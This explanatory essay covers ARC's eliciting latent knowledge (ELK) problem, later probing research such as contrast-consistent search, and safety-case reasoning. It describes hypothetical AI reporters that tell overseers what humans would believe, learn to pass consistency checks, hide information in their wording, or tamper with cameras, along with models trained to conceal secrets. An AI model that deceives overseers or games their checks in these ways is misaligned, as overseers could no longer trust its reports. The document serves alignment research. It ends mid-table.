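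Harris and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first. This tendency would favour the direct translator if translating the predictor's knowledge is simpler than working out what a person would believe. It could also favour the human simulator because, as Christiano and colleagues note, the predictor needs a good model of human behaviour anyway, and the reporter could plausibly reuse it.

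Chance may also play a part. Harris and colleagues trained a small language model to judge users' answers to one-digit sums. They simulated markers who rewarded it for accepting wrong answers, some more generously than others, and each prompt stated how suggestible the marker was. After training, they told the model that the marker was not suggestible at all. It then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without these descriptions. But of the nine training runs, which differed only in their random seed, six learned to respond to the description and three kept agreeing with users. The three may also have fitted their training rewards less well, so the result does not clearly show that models with equal fit can behave differently.

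To support the claim that their reporter is honest, the engineers would need evidence about the training method itself. They could then replace the side-claim with the narrower claim that if this method produces a reporter that matches the easy answers, that reporter will also answer hard questions honestly. To refute this, a reviewer would have to argue that the method could produce a human simulator, not merely that a human simulator is possible.

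ARC already relies on a judgement of this kind when it sets aside the "banana" reporter. If the training answers come from before 2022, that reporter would match every label, so Good's measure cannot distinguish either it or a human simulator from a direct translator. ARC can treat the two counterexamples differently only by judging what training tends to find. In its later strategies, ARC tries to find training questions that the human simulator would answer incorrectly, or to change the inductive bias so that training is more likely to produce the direct translator.

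## Repairs to the proposal and the counterexamples to them

Christiano and colleagues first try three ways of improving the labels, then try penalties on the reporter. Each repair addresses an earlier counterexample, and the breaker then finds a new one.

### Labels from the person at the controls

In the first repair, a person operates the SmartVault's machinery, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of three and builds a plan around one of them. An observer thinks of three others, sees no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that simulates this observer will contradict the operator's label, while the direct translator will match it unless the operator has fooled the predictor too.

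The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a far more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter still uses the human Bayes net, but it draws the best conclusions it can from that net. Perfect inference would take too much computation, so the breaker claims only that the reporter detects the operator's tricks whenever the predictor does. When the predictor misses a trick, the direct translator also gives the wrong answer. The two reporters therefore do equally well in training.

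A reporter that simulates a human observer gives a different answer from an honest reporter once the SmartVault's AI finds an attack that no person could have planned. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts the computer's memory through a property of transistors that people do not understand. The simulated observer, however thorough, does not know the physics, so the reporter that relies on them says that nothing is wrong.

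An assurance case for the repaired strategy would need the side-claim that any reporter matching the operator's labels reports what the predictor knows. The counterexample casts doubt on this side-claim, because a reporter can also match the labels by making better use of what people know.

### Science with AI help

One repair is for people to learn the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean anything people do to improve their understanding of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment, and they suppose that AI assistants speed it up. They let the builder assume that these assistants are honest, although nobody has shown how to train such assistants safely. An operator who understood the transistor attack could carry it out and label it correctly, and a reporter limited to people's old knowledge would get that label wrong.

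The breaker objects this time that the repair may take too much computation. The predictor acquired its knowledge through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss. Scientists make changes that they understand, and they may need more computation to reach the same knowledge. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful version might take much less computation than training a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does.

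ARC wants a strategy that adds only a little computation to the training of the original system. If honesty required much more, some developers would have a reason to do without it. With limited computation, the assistants may be unable to teach people everything the predictor knows. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people possible within that limit will then match every label and still miss attacks that depend on what those people haven't been taught.

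This counterexample casts doubt on the assumption that people have the resources to acquire the knowledge they need to label the hard cases. A safety engineer might attach it to a claim about those resources, and a developer whose resources were not limited in this way could still try to argue that the reporter is honest. A builder in ARC's game could reply that groups of people can learn anything that gradient descent can learn, using similar resources. Christiano and colleagues would accept this as an answer to the breaker, but they do not see how the builder would show that it is true.

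### A better model with no diamond in it

If gradient descent is the more efficient way to learn, people could use it to improve their own model. Imitative generalisation does this by searching through the changes people could make to their Bayes net. Another model predicts what forecasts people would make after adopting each change. The search selects the change that gives the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes people think improbable. People then adopt the new net, use it to operate the SmartVault and label the results.

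If this worked, people would have the best model the budget allowed, including knowledge that science could not reach on the same budget. Their labels would expose a reporter that relied on science alone. Christiano and colleagues call the method speculative, but again grant that it works.

The builder hopes that the search will add facts about transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the net that forecasts the video best may contain neither. Worse, it may keep the old names but change what they stand for, and people may not notice. Even with excellent forecasts of the video, they would then have no way to label whether the diamond was in the room.

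Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. An ontology here is the set of things a model uses to describe the world. An AI might think in terms of atoms where people think of solid objects, or it might predict the distant future from broad social patterns without representing any individual's beliefs. They worry most about a messier mismatch, in which people would not recognise the AI's concepts as either more or less detailed versions of their own. In 2021 they pointed to large language models, which contained some structures that researchers recognised and many that they did not. Christiano and colleagues could not say whether matching up the two ontologies was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

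After training finds an unfamiliar net, people might still be able to match it to their own concepts. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. Working out the rules without help might take humanity tens of thousands of years. With the code and a way to watch it produce the world we know, people might find the right correspondence in a few years, and it might then seem obvious. Even a few years is too long for a training procedure, so the builder needs a rule that makes training choose the right correspondence.

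### Penalising complexity

Such a rule can take the form of a penalty. Training then tries to minimise

loss on the questions + λ × penalty

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. When both reporters match every label, training prefers whichever has the lower penalty. The builder therefore needs a penalty that is always higher for the human simulator.

One natural repair is to penalize the reporter's complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, even to answer a single question, while a direct translator needs only a method for finding each human concept in the predictor's net. The example code from Christiano and colleagues penalizes the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters.

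The breaker replies by making the predictor's net bigger. The human simulator stays the same size, because it depends only on the human net, but the recipes may get longer. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. The recipe may be short if the predictor represents the room as solid objects, but it may need more steps for molecules, more again for atoms, and still more for the fields of fundamental physics. Eventually the recipe could be longer than the whole human model, which would contradict the builder's assumption that locating a concept is simpler than simulating a person.

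Christiano and colleagues admit that the example is not particularly realistic and that it cannot go on forever because the physical world has finite complexity, but it still counts as a counterexample under their rules.

### Penalising computation time

The builder can instead penalise slow reporters. The human simulator has to do inference in the human net to answer any question, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed.

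The direct translator can still be slow. If the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes and a question depends on many of them, even a little work on each node takes a long time. But the human simulator also has more to do than before. To match the operator's labels, it must reason as well as it can about every trick, which may get harder as the predictor improves. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's own reasoning, so its advantage over the simulator may grow.

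To defeat this penalty, the breaker must assume that the training questions never require very hard reasoning from the human simulator. Some hard questions don't help the builder. If the video shows an encrypted message, the human simulator cannot decode it, but the predictor probably can't either, so the direct translator has no advantage. The builder needs questions that are hard to answer from the human model but easy to answer from the predictor's results. Direct translation must also save more time than any shortcut available to the human simulator.

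Christiano and colleagues say that this counterexample offers "much more hope" than the earlier ones, because they cannot rule out a clever set of questions that meets these conditions. They also think that checking the reporter's answers for consistency could help. By their method, they still reject the time penalty as it stands, as they do the complexity penalty.

An assurance case could show how the two objections differ. The objection to the complexity penalty describes a predictor that the engineers did not choose and may not understand. The objection to the time penalty depends partly on the training questions, which they chose, so they could record it as a defeater not yet refuted and look for harder questions. Either objection would leave the claim that the reporter is honest unsupported, but only the second would give the engineers an obvious next task.

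### Penalising late information

A predictor that computes events in order finishes the video last. The human simulator needs the video because it depends on what people will see, but the direct translator can use facts the predictor computed earlier.

The builder therefore penalizes the reporter for all the computation behind the parts of the predictor it reads, and for its own computation. Without the second penalty, a reporter could avoid the first by reading only the inputs and redoing the predictor's work. Suppose a thief takes the diamond behind a fake screen, and much later the screen rips where the camera can see it. The direct translator can answer "no, the diamond is gone" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, while the human simulator needs the later computation that determines whether the screen will rip.

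This assumes that the predictor learns what happened before it learns what people will believe. The breaker responds with a new robber who reverses the order. The robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. At that point, the theft is still uncertain, but it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe.

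A reporter can lower its penalty by stopping as soon as it finds either a reason to think the diamond will be there or a reason to think people will believe it is there. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, training may favour it. The reporter will then give the wrong answer about the robber.

Unlike a plain human simulator, this reporter may also be able to translate honestly and use the shortcut only when that is quicker. Christiano and colleagues suggest that if a penalty forced bad reporters to contain a direct translator, imitative generalisation might let people extract it and discard the shortcuts. They thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that they could improve their penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to contain a direct translator.

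### Penalising reporters that fit many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th nodes of the predictor's net are equal. In a different net, those nodes would mean something else, so the answers would be gibberish. A human simulator reads only the nodes for the video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way.

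The builder keeps the complexity penalty and adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of the number of predictors with which the reporter gives plausible answers. The breaker replies with a human simulator that has memorised its own predictor. Before each answer, the simulator runs a random check on the predictor and answers with nonsense if it is not the one memorised. The simulator gives plausible answers with only one predictor, so it avoids the new penalty, but the memorised description makes it more complex.

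A simplified count in bits shows when this works. Suppose it takes P bits to describe the predictor, H bits to describe the human simulator and T bits to describe the direct translator. There are then 2ᴾ possible predictors. Suppose also that the direct translator fits so few of them that knowing it fits saves S bits in describing the right one. With logarithms to base 2, the total penalties are roughly:

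- **Plain human simulator:** H + P, because it fits nearly all the predictors.
- **Human simulator with a memorised predictor:** H + P, because it stores P extra bits.
- **Direct translator:** T + P − S.

The direct translator wins if T − S is less than H. Suppose the predictor takes a million bits to describe, H is 1,000, T is 5,000 and S is 4,500. The direct translator then wins by 500 bits, although it is five times as complex as the human simulator.

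But S cannot be greater than P, because a description can't be shortened by more bits than it contains. If the predictor takes only 300 bits to describe, the direct translator's total is at least 5,000 and the human simulator's is 1,300. The penalty relies on the reporter's complexity containing information about the predictor. The counterexample attacks this assumption by using a predictor so simple that there is little such information.

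### One predictor that defeats three penalties

The last counterexample needs a predictor with a short description, while the objections to the complexity and time penalties need one with a vast number of nodes. Christiano and colleagues point out that a predictor can have both properties. A model of low-level physics, for example, may contain an enormous number of atoms that all follow the same few laws.

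They work through a case based on the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. Every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor follows each cell under these rules.

The people in this imaginary world see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they infer objects from how the totals change. One kind of object has five cells and moves diagonally. If someone asks whether there is one at a particular place, the direct translator looks for the exact pattern of cells, while the human simulator works out what people would infer from the totals.

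| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| What it has to store | the pattern of cells for each object | how each object moves and changes |
| What it has to compute | whether every cell in a pattern matches | which histories of objects fit the totals |
| How this grows as objects get larger | in proportion to the number of cells | more slowly |

Christiano and colleagues assume but do not prove the slower growth in the last row. If they are right, in a world with large enough objects the direct translator is more complex and slower than the human simulator. The rules of the world remain just as short, so the penalty on fitting many predictors cannot offset the direct translator's disadvantage. The counterexample to the penalty on late information needs an additional element, such as the robber who tampers with the camera first.

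The example depends on the predictor being simple, and it might not be. A predictor also has to know how its world starts out, and if that world contains people, describing them takes a lot of information. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, because a human simulator describes people just as well as a direct translator does and so shortens that part of the description by the same amount. They say the question "isn't completely settled".

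A counterexample of this kind is easy to miss in an assurance case. Suppose engineers argue that the complexity penalty favours honesty when the translation is short, and that a long translation must come from a complicated predictor, which the penalty on fitting many predictors can handle. They might record the two original objections as separate defeaters, mark each as addressed, and keep them as comments, as the engineers did in the light fitting example. Neither half of the argument covers the Game of Life, which has a long translation but a simple predictor.

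The comments would help a reviewer who thought to combine them. But the calculation in Assurance 2.0 does not test whether two old objections could be true together, so the reviewer would have to attach a new defeater. In ARC's method, a new proposal has to handle the features behind all earlier counterexamples at once.

### The 2022 prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a public contest for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine features that make the problem hard, including severe ontology mismatch, a very large predictor with a short description, and tampering that no later action can reveal. A proposal had to work in a situation with all nine, or argue that some of them were impossible or could not occur together.

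A proposal could qualify for a prize without solving the problem, as long as the breaker would need to add something new to the situation to defeat it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) advertised prizes from $5,000 to $50,000, with the top amount for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC also gave four people between $1,000 and $5,000 each for existing proposals, and put the counterexamples to those proposals on the list.

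The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reported 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* reported 197 proposals by the end of the contest. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won a $50,000 prize. Most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, though several contained ideas or counterexamples new to it.

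Partial success therefore earned money, and the amount depended partly on how much the breaker had to assume. One popular proposal rewarded the reporter for answers that helped a second AI with tasks such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should contain information useful for this, but a dishonest reporter could hide the same information in its choice of words. The Alignment Research Center thought such hidden channels were almost always available, so it gave proposals defeated by this objection only an honourable mention.

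Other entrants closed that channel by limiting the wording of answers and requiring them to be consistent. The breaker then had to assume that the reporter could hide information in plausible details that nobody could check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. In a more realistic case, people suspect tampering, and the reporter could invent much of what lies behind the video. The Alignment Research Center considered the breaker's assumption a substantial addition and awarded prizes to the proposals that forced the breaker to make it.

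Another prizewinning approach trained a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. The first predictor might be so simple that answering honestly was the easiest policy, and each later reporter would need only a small change to stay honest. The counterexample is a predictor that starts to use a second way of modelling the world, such as tracking whole moving objects in the Game of Life as well as cells. An honest reporter would immediately need a second set of translations, even if the predictor hardly used the new method, and adding a human simulator for that part might be simpler.

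Some entrants tried to strengthen the penalty on reporters that fit many predictors by also penalising those that could easily be adapted to fit others. The breaker responded with a human simulator so scrambled that adapting it would be as hard as building a new one. The proposal received an honourable mention.

At least one counterexample was uncertain. One proposal was to compress the predictor's internal state so that a reporter could answer questions from it but could not tell what people would believe. The breaker's counterexample was a compression method that works by simulating people, but the Alignment Research Center was not sure that any computer could run it in a reasonable time. The center also acknowledged making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

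The judges compared how pessimistic different counterexamples were, much as a safety engineer might compare residual risks. The comparison affected how much entrants were paid, but a proposal with a known counterexample still did not count as a solution.

### The odds in 2021, and later work

When Christiano and colleagues published their report in December 2021, he put the chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50%. He saw a 25% chance that, within a year, major progress would change their picture of the problem. His co-authors held different views. The contest did not produce a solution, and ARC published counterexamples to all the main families of proposals.

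The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then turned to more general mathematics. On its blog, it announced a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, the default assumption that two things are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Formalising this assumption is an open problem that ARC called "currently central" to its approach to ELK.

The 2026 work by Friedl and colleagues offers theorems about ELK but no method for solving it. One theorem is mildly encouraging for builders who want better labels. In suitable environments, a sufficiently capable model with enough information to work out an answer will always guess correctly. Its honest answers are therefore true, so training on correct labels would never penalize it for honesty.

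The theorem that error-free labels cannot guarantee honesty also applies to this repair, because an operator who labels their own tricks correctly could still miss the transistor attack. Its assumptions do not rule out the human simulator.

But the theorem covers only training strategies with no preference among models that do equally well. A penalty creates such a preference, so the theorem does not rule out the penalties in the report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). This fits ARC's advice to entrants in 2022. ARC suspected that better data alone could not solve ELK, and that the loss would probably have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its answers.

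The theorem also does not address ontology mismatch, where a model and its developers describe the world differently. Friedl and colleagues note that even defining the problem may be difficult in this case. If a question concerns something that has no counterpart in the model's description of the world, it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

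## Consistency checks: a counterexample later tested on language models

The penalties on properties such as complexity and speed depend on how the reporter works internally. Christiano and colleagues also propose penalizing reporters whose answers are inconsistent across situations. A human simulator treats each situation separately and gives whatever answer a person would find convincing. Suppose two plans are nearly identical, but the tampering is obvious on camera in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the first looks suspicious.

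### A telltale correlation

Christiano and colleagues also give a subtler example. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. Over all plans, there is a 1% chance that the SmartVault stops the robber and a 1% chance that it tampers with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. But some plans repeatedly access the same location in memory, which can be a first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor assigns these plans a 49% chance of tampering. People can see the repeated access but don't know it matters, so they still put the chance at 1%.

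For these plans, the predictor gives the diamond about a 50% chance of looking safe. The human simulator explains that forecast using what people believe. People consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations, and either is enough by itself. The simulator therefore splits the 50% between them and almost never reports both. The direct translator reports the predictor's own probabilities.

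| | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of tampering | 25% | 49% |
| Chance that the diamond is safe | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of both | under 1% | about 0.5% |
| Chance of both if the two were independent | about 6% | about 0.5% |

The human simulator's two answers are strongly linked because of how people reason, not because of anything in the vault. A penalty on such links would favour the direct translator. If developers chose the situations to compare at random, a dishonest reporter would also have to keep its answers consistent across a vast number of them, and answering honestly might take less computation.

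### A reporter that learns to look consistent

The breaker replies with a reporter that learns to pass the checks. It starts with the human simulator's answers, looks for events that would show a telltale link, and adjusts its answers to offset it. In the robber's case, it would report tampering and a safe diamond together more often.

To do this, the reporter must identify where people's expectations are wrong, which could require running the enormous predictor many times. The breaker therefore assumes a model of intermediate size exists. If the human net has N nodes, the intermediate model has 2N and the predictor has 10¹² × N, the reporter can run the intermediate model many times and still do much less computation than a direct translator.

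Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists. If it didn't, the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth, but choosing between consistent stories also seems to require assumptions, such as that simple models which have worked before will work again. However, they call the cheating strategy a rough sketch and their argument "very far from watertight". They think it quite possible that some consistency check would give honesty a large advantage, and they kept such checks in several of the approaches that excited them most.

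### Contrast-consistent search

A year later, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) tested a much simpler consistency check on real language models. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a larger model's internal activations. The method has four steps.

1. The researchers turn each yes-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
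2. They run the language model on each statement and record its activations.
3. They subtract the average activation for all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". This stops the probe from simply detecting the last word.
4. They train the probe to give each statement a probability of being true. Nobody tells it the right answers.

Training minimises this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

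[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min{p⁺, p⁻}²

Here p⁺ is the probability the probe assigns to the "Yes" statement and p⁻ the probability it assigns to the "No" statement. The first term, the consistency term, is zero when the two add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the loss includes a second term, the confidence term, which is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is near zero. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

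Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Excluding one model that had already trained on most of the datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time. A probe trained on the correct answers was right 83.7% of the time.

The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. This worked on only one model, UnifiedQA, whose accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe evidently picked up information that did not reach the model's output. However, correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have fallen because the prompt was unfamiliar rather than because the model copied the mistakes. Burns and colleagues did not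 test CCS on models that actively lie.

They justified the method by arguing that few other features of a language model are likely to share truth's consistency properties. ARC's counterexample gives a reason to doubt this because it describes something other than honest translation that looks just as consistent.

### Why other features pass the check

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss cannot tell truth from any other feature that divides questions into two groups. Take whether a question contains the word "cats". Suppose a probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if it does, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 if it does not. The loss is then:

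- **With "cats":** [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min{1, 0}² = 0
- **Without "cats":** [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min{0, 1}² = 0

No probe can do better than zero. Yet this one answers "yes" to "Are cats mammals?" and also to "Are cats reptiles?"

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved another theorem for probabilities in between. If each output of the probe that gave 0.9 and 0.2 is replaced with 1 minus itself, the new outputs are 0.1 and 0.8. The probe's answer changes from "yes" to "no", but the consistency term is still 0.01. The confidence term also stays the same under Farquhar and colleagues' correction to the original formula, which treats probabilities near 1 like those near 0. Changing the answers to selected questions in this way can turn a probe into one that gives any chosen set of answers with the same loss.

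The theorems show that such probes exist but don't show that training finds them. A probe that takes a weighted sum of activations may be unable to express a particular feature, and training may prefer one feature to another. The human simulator counterexample also left open whether training would produce the simulator.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested what training does in practice by adding distracting features to the text and training each kind of probe from 50 random starting points. They used three language models, including Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters.

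In one experiment, the probes had to tell whether a film review was positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. The probes for Chinchilla classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding them cut accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes could tell "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

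A more realistic version mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice, who "thinks it is positive" or "thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The CCS probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similar result.

In a third version, the task was to identify the topic of a passage, and the text included no opinion on that passage. Instead, the examples in the prompt showed that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla answered wrongly about companies but did well on other topics. Two simpler methods, which group activations without checking consistency, still scored well on companies, as did the probes for T5-FLAN-XXL.

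In the first two experiments, by contrast, the simpler methods mostly failed in the same way as CCS. One of them, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction in which the activations vary most. It agreed with CCS more often than two unrelated methods of the same accuracy would. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that all these methods find the most prominent feature, which is sometimes the truth.

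These results confirm that the CCS loss does not single out knowledge, but they do not show that the models deceived anyone. Probes trained on the correct answers worked well in all the experiments, so the activations contained the information that the CCS probes missed. No probe failed in the way ARC had imagined, by computing what the checks would look for. Farquhar and colleagues did not test ARC's penalty, which compares answers across many situations and is used alongside human labels.

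The probes may not have detected Alice's opinion at all, but only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in it matched the one at the end of the prompt. Even so, Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency checks to have similar trouble, because powerful models can simulate what other people believe, and those beliefs can be consistent too. They say Burns replied that there may be only a few features that are consistent in this way, so researchers could examine each one. They disagree, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

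### Eliciting knowledge in 2025 and 2026

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) explains why CCS works well in some cases and badly in others. The paper tests CCS on nine datasets with one small model, Llama-2-7b. Accuracy was 99% or 100% on some simple datasets, such as statements about cities, and close to chance on others.

They then trained probes on each half of the loss separately. On five datasets where CCS did well, the consistency term alone gave average accuracies of 60% to 70%, while the confidence term alone gave 81% to 100%. The confidence term steers the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. In a good dataset, the two statements in a pair differ mainly in whether they are true, so one of those directions tends to separate true statements from false ones. Schouten and Bloem found that CCS was unreliable on datasets whose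 pairs did not isolate a single feature.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on models from the Llama 3.1 family. Some used no labels, and others trained on easy labelled questions, as in ARC's original proposal. Adding a character's opinion to solutions of school mathematics problems lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2.

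They found a similar problem without adding anything to the text. When they asked whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the political leaning of the statements better than their accuracy.

Training on easy questions had one notable success, in ranking safe computer scripts above malicious ones when almost all the available examples were safe. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while no other method scored above 0.75. But the same approach scored only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model.

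For practical use, ARC had suggested training many different reporters and treating a plan as problematic if any of them reported tampering. Canavan and colleagues combined up to 256 probes, which helped in some cases but not reliably. They added up the probes' scores instead of acting on an alarm from any single probe, so this was not a direct test of ARC's suggestion.

Other results are more encouraging. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which a model labels a set of questions, and the labels are then revised until they are logically consistent and help predict one another. In one version, the model trains on most of the labels, relabels the rest, and repeats. Canavan and colleagues report that, for small datasets, training on the resulting labels worked as well as training on correct ones.

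*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for such results. The pretrained model estimates how likely different sets of answers are to go together, and the method chooses the most likely set. This fits ARC's point that consistency must be combined with other assumptions. But a model that learned from human writing may also assign high probability to common human mistakes, so the explanation does not rule out a human simulator.

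Some evidence also suggests that more capable models represent truth more uniformly. Earlier research had found that the direction separating true from false affirmative statements differed from the direction for truth in general. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that the two directions become more alike as models improve.

Two other studies looked at knowledge that a model conceals. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They could recover the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, published later that year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One model, for example,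 gave replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. They then measured whether various techniques helped another AI guess the secret. The best techniques involved writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue.

These models concealed something only because researchers had trained them to. The researchers knew each secret, so they could tell when a technique had worked. A developer who wants answers that nobody can check cannot test a technique this way. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method may therefore fail without anyone noticing until it does serious harm.

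### How the evidence changed the objection

An assurance case that relied on CCS might include the claim that a particular probe reports what the model knows. The evidence would be the probe's low loss, and the side-claim would be that only knowledge produces a low loss. ARC's counterexample suggests an objection to the side-claim, because something other than knowledge may also produce a low loss.

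In 2021 this doubt was tentative and rested on an argument that ARC itself considered weak, but it would still have left the side-claim unsupported. The results Burns and colleagues published in 2022 would not have removed it. An accuracy of 71.2% shows that low-loss probes often track the truth, but it does not rule out that probes tracking something else could also have a low loss.

The 2023 theorem proved that some feature other than knowledge gives an equally low loss, so the side-claim is false. The top claim is only unsupported, since a particular probe may still report what the model knows. The objection is therefore a sustained undercutting defeater for the top claim, where "sustained" means that investigation has shown the objection to be true. The probes that classified ordinary film reviews well were still just as accurate. For a probe trained on reviews with Alice's opinions,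 the engineers would also have direct evidence that it failed to classify the reviews, which would rebut the top claim.

The engineers could repair the argument by narrowing the side-claim to say that training finds the truth if the pairs of statements differ mainly in whether they are true. Schouten and Bloem's results give this some support, but the engineers would have to show that their own data meet the condition. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that even CCS needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases. On questions too hard for people, the data might contain a prominent feature that nobody can detect, so the repaired argument would not support the probe's answers to those questions.

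The successes of 2025 and 2026 do not refute the defeater either, because recovering a secret with another technique does not make the CCS loss any better at identifying knowledge. The engineers might be able to use these successes in a different argument for the top claim.

### Whether a reviewer could have accepted it in 2021

A reviewer who wanted to accept the doubt as a residual risk in 2021 would have had little evidence of how likely it was. ARC gave no probability that a reporter would learn to look consistent, but it suspected that a way of cheating always existed, which does not suggest that the risk was negligible.

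The harm from a misleading reporter would have depended on how people used it. In a laboratory experiment where they already knew the answers, it would have wasted some time, and a reviewer could have accepted the doubt without estimating its likelihood. If the reporter had been the only safeguard against plans that nobody could understand, the possible harm would have been severe and the likelihood unknown, so a reviewer could not properly have accepted the doubt. The safety case would also not have been indefeasible, since in 2021 it was easy to imagine a proof or an experiment that would change the judgement.

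In practice, a reviewer also could not have investigated the doubt very far, because ARC had sketched one family of consistency checks but said it was unclear how to define such checks in general. The right response would have been to leave the case open and ask the engineers to specify their check. Once Burns and colleagues had published an exact loss, the doubt became easy to investigate, since the proof that other features satisfy that loss takes only a few lines. After that, a reviewer would have had little excuse for accepting the doubt without investigating it.

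Anyone who had accepted the doubt for a system using CCS would have had to review their written reasons in 2023 because of the theorem. It would have removed their justification if they had written that other features were unlikely to pass the check, but not if they had written that people would verify every answer anyway. The theorem does not prove that every earlier acceptance was a mistake, because reviewers can only judge a risk by what people know at the time.

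## Air traffic control and aircraft: accepting a system with doubts left over

A reviewer in 2021 could not estimate how often a reporter would learn to look consistent. Engineers who work on aviation systems usually have more evidence, including test results and flight records, and more chances to correct a mistake before it spreads through a fleet. They still cannot remove every doubt, so they need grounds for deciding which to accept.

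### Two aircraft with one code

Air traffic controllers give each aircraft a radar code (the discrete SSR code), which their software uses to tell aircraft apart. If two aircraft in the same airspace share a code, the software may display the altitude of one as the altitude of the other. A controller who trusts the display could then let two aircraft come too close together.

*Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) uses this problem as an example. It draws on experience with a safety case that Raytheon Canada developed for an air traffic management system delivered to Nav Canada, the country's air navigation provider.

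Duplicate codes are not necessarily rare, but controllers and pilots normally resolve them before they become serious. The claim in the example is therefore that codes are unique over a tolerable interval of X seconds, and a duplicate counts against it only if it lasts too long. Any ordinary duplicate would defeat the stronger claim that no two aircraft ever share a code, but to defeat this one, a breaker would have to describe a duplicate that nobody notices or corrects in time.

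Diemert and colleagues raise two doubts about the claim. An aircraft arriving from another airspace may bring a code that is already in use, or a controller and a pilot may misunderstand each other. They examine the first doubt in detail and answer that the system will detect the duplicate code and somebody will resolve it, all within X seconds.

At each step, the engineers write a rule that rates the confidence a given set of evidence provides as unknown, low, moderate or high. For example, an inspection and tests of sorting software might give moderate confidence that it has no defects, and a formal proof would raise that confidence. The engineers can add the proof to the case before anyone has produced it and mark it as unavailable. The case then shows both what they know now and what they plan to find out.

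The air traffic control example looks like this:

| Point in question | Support so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
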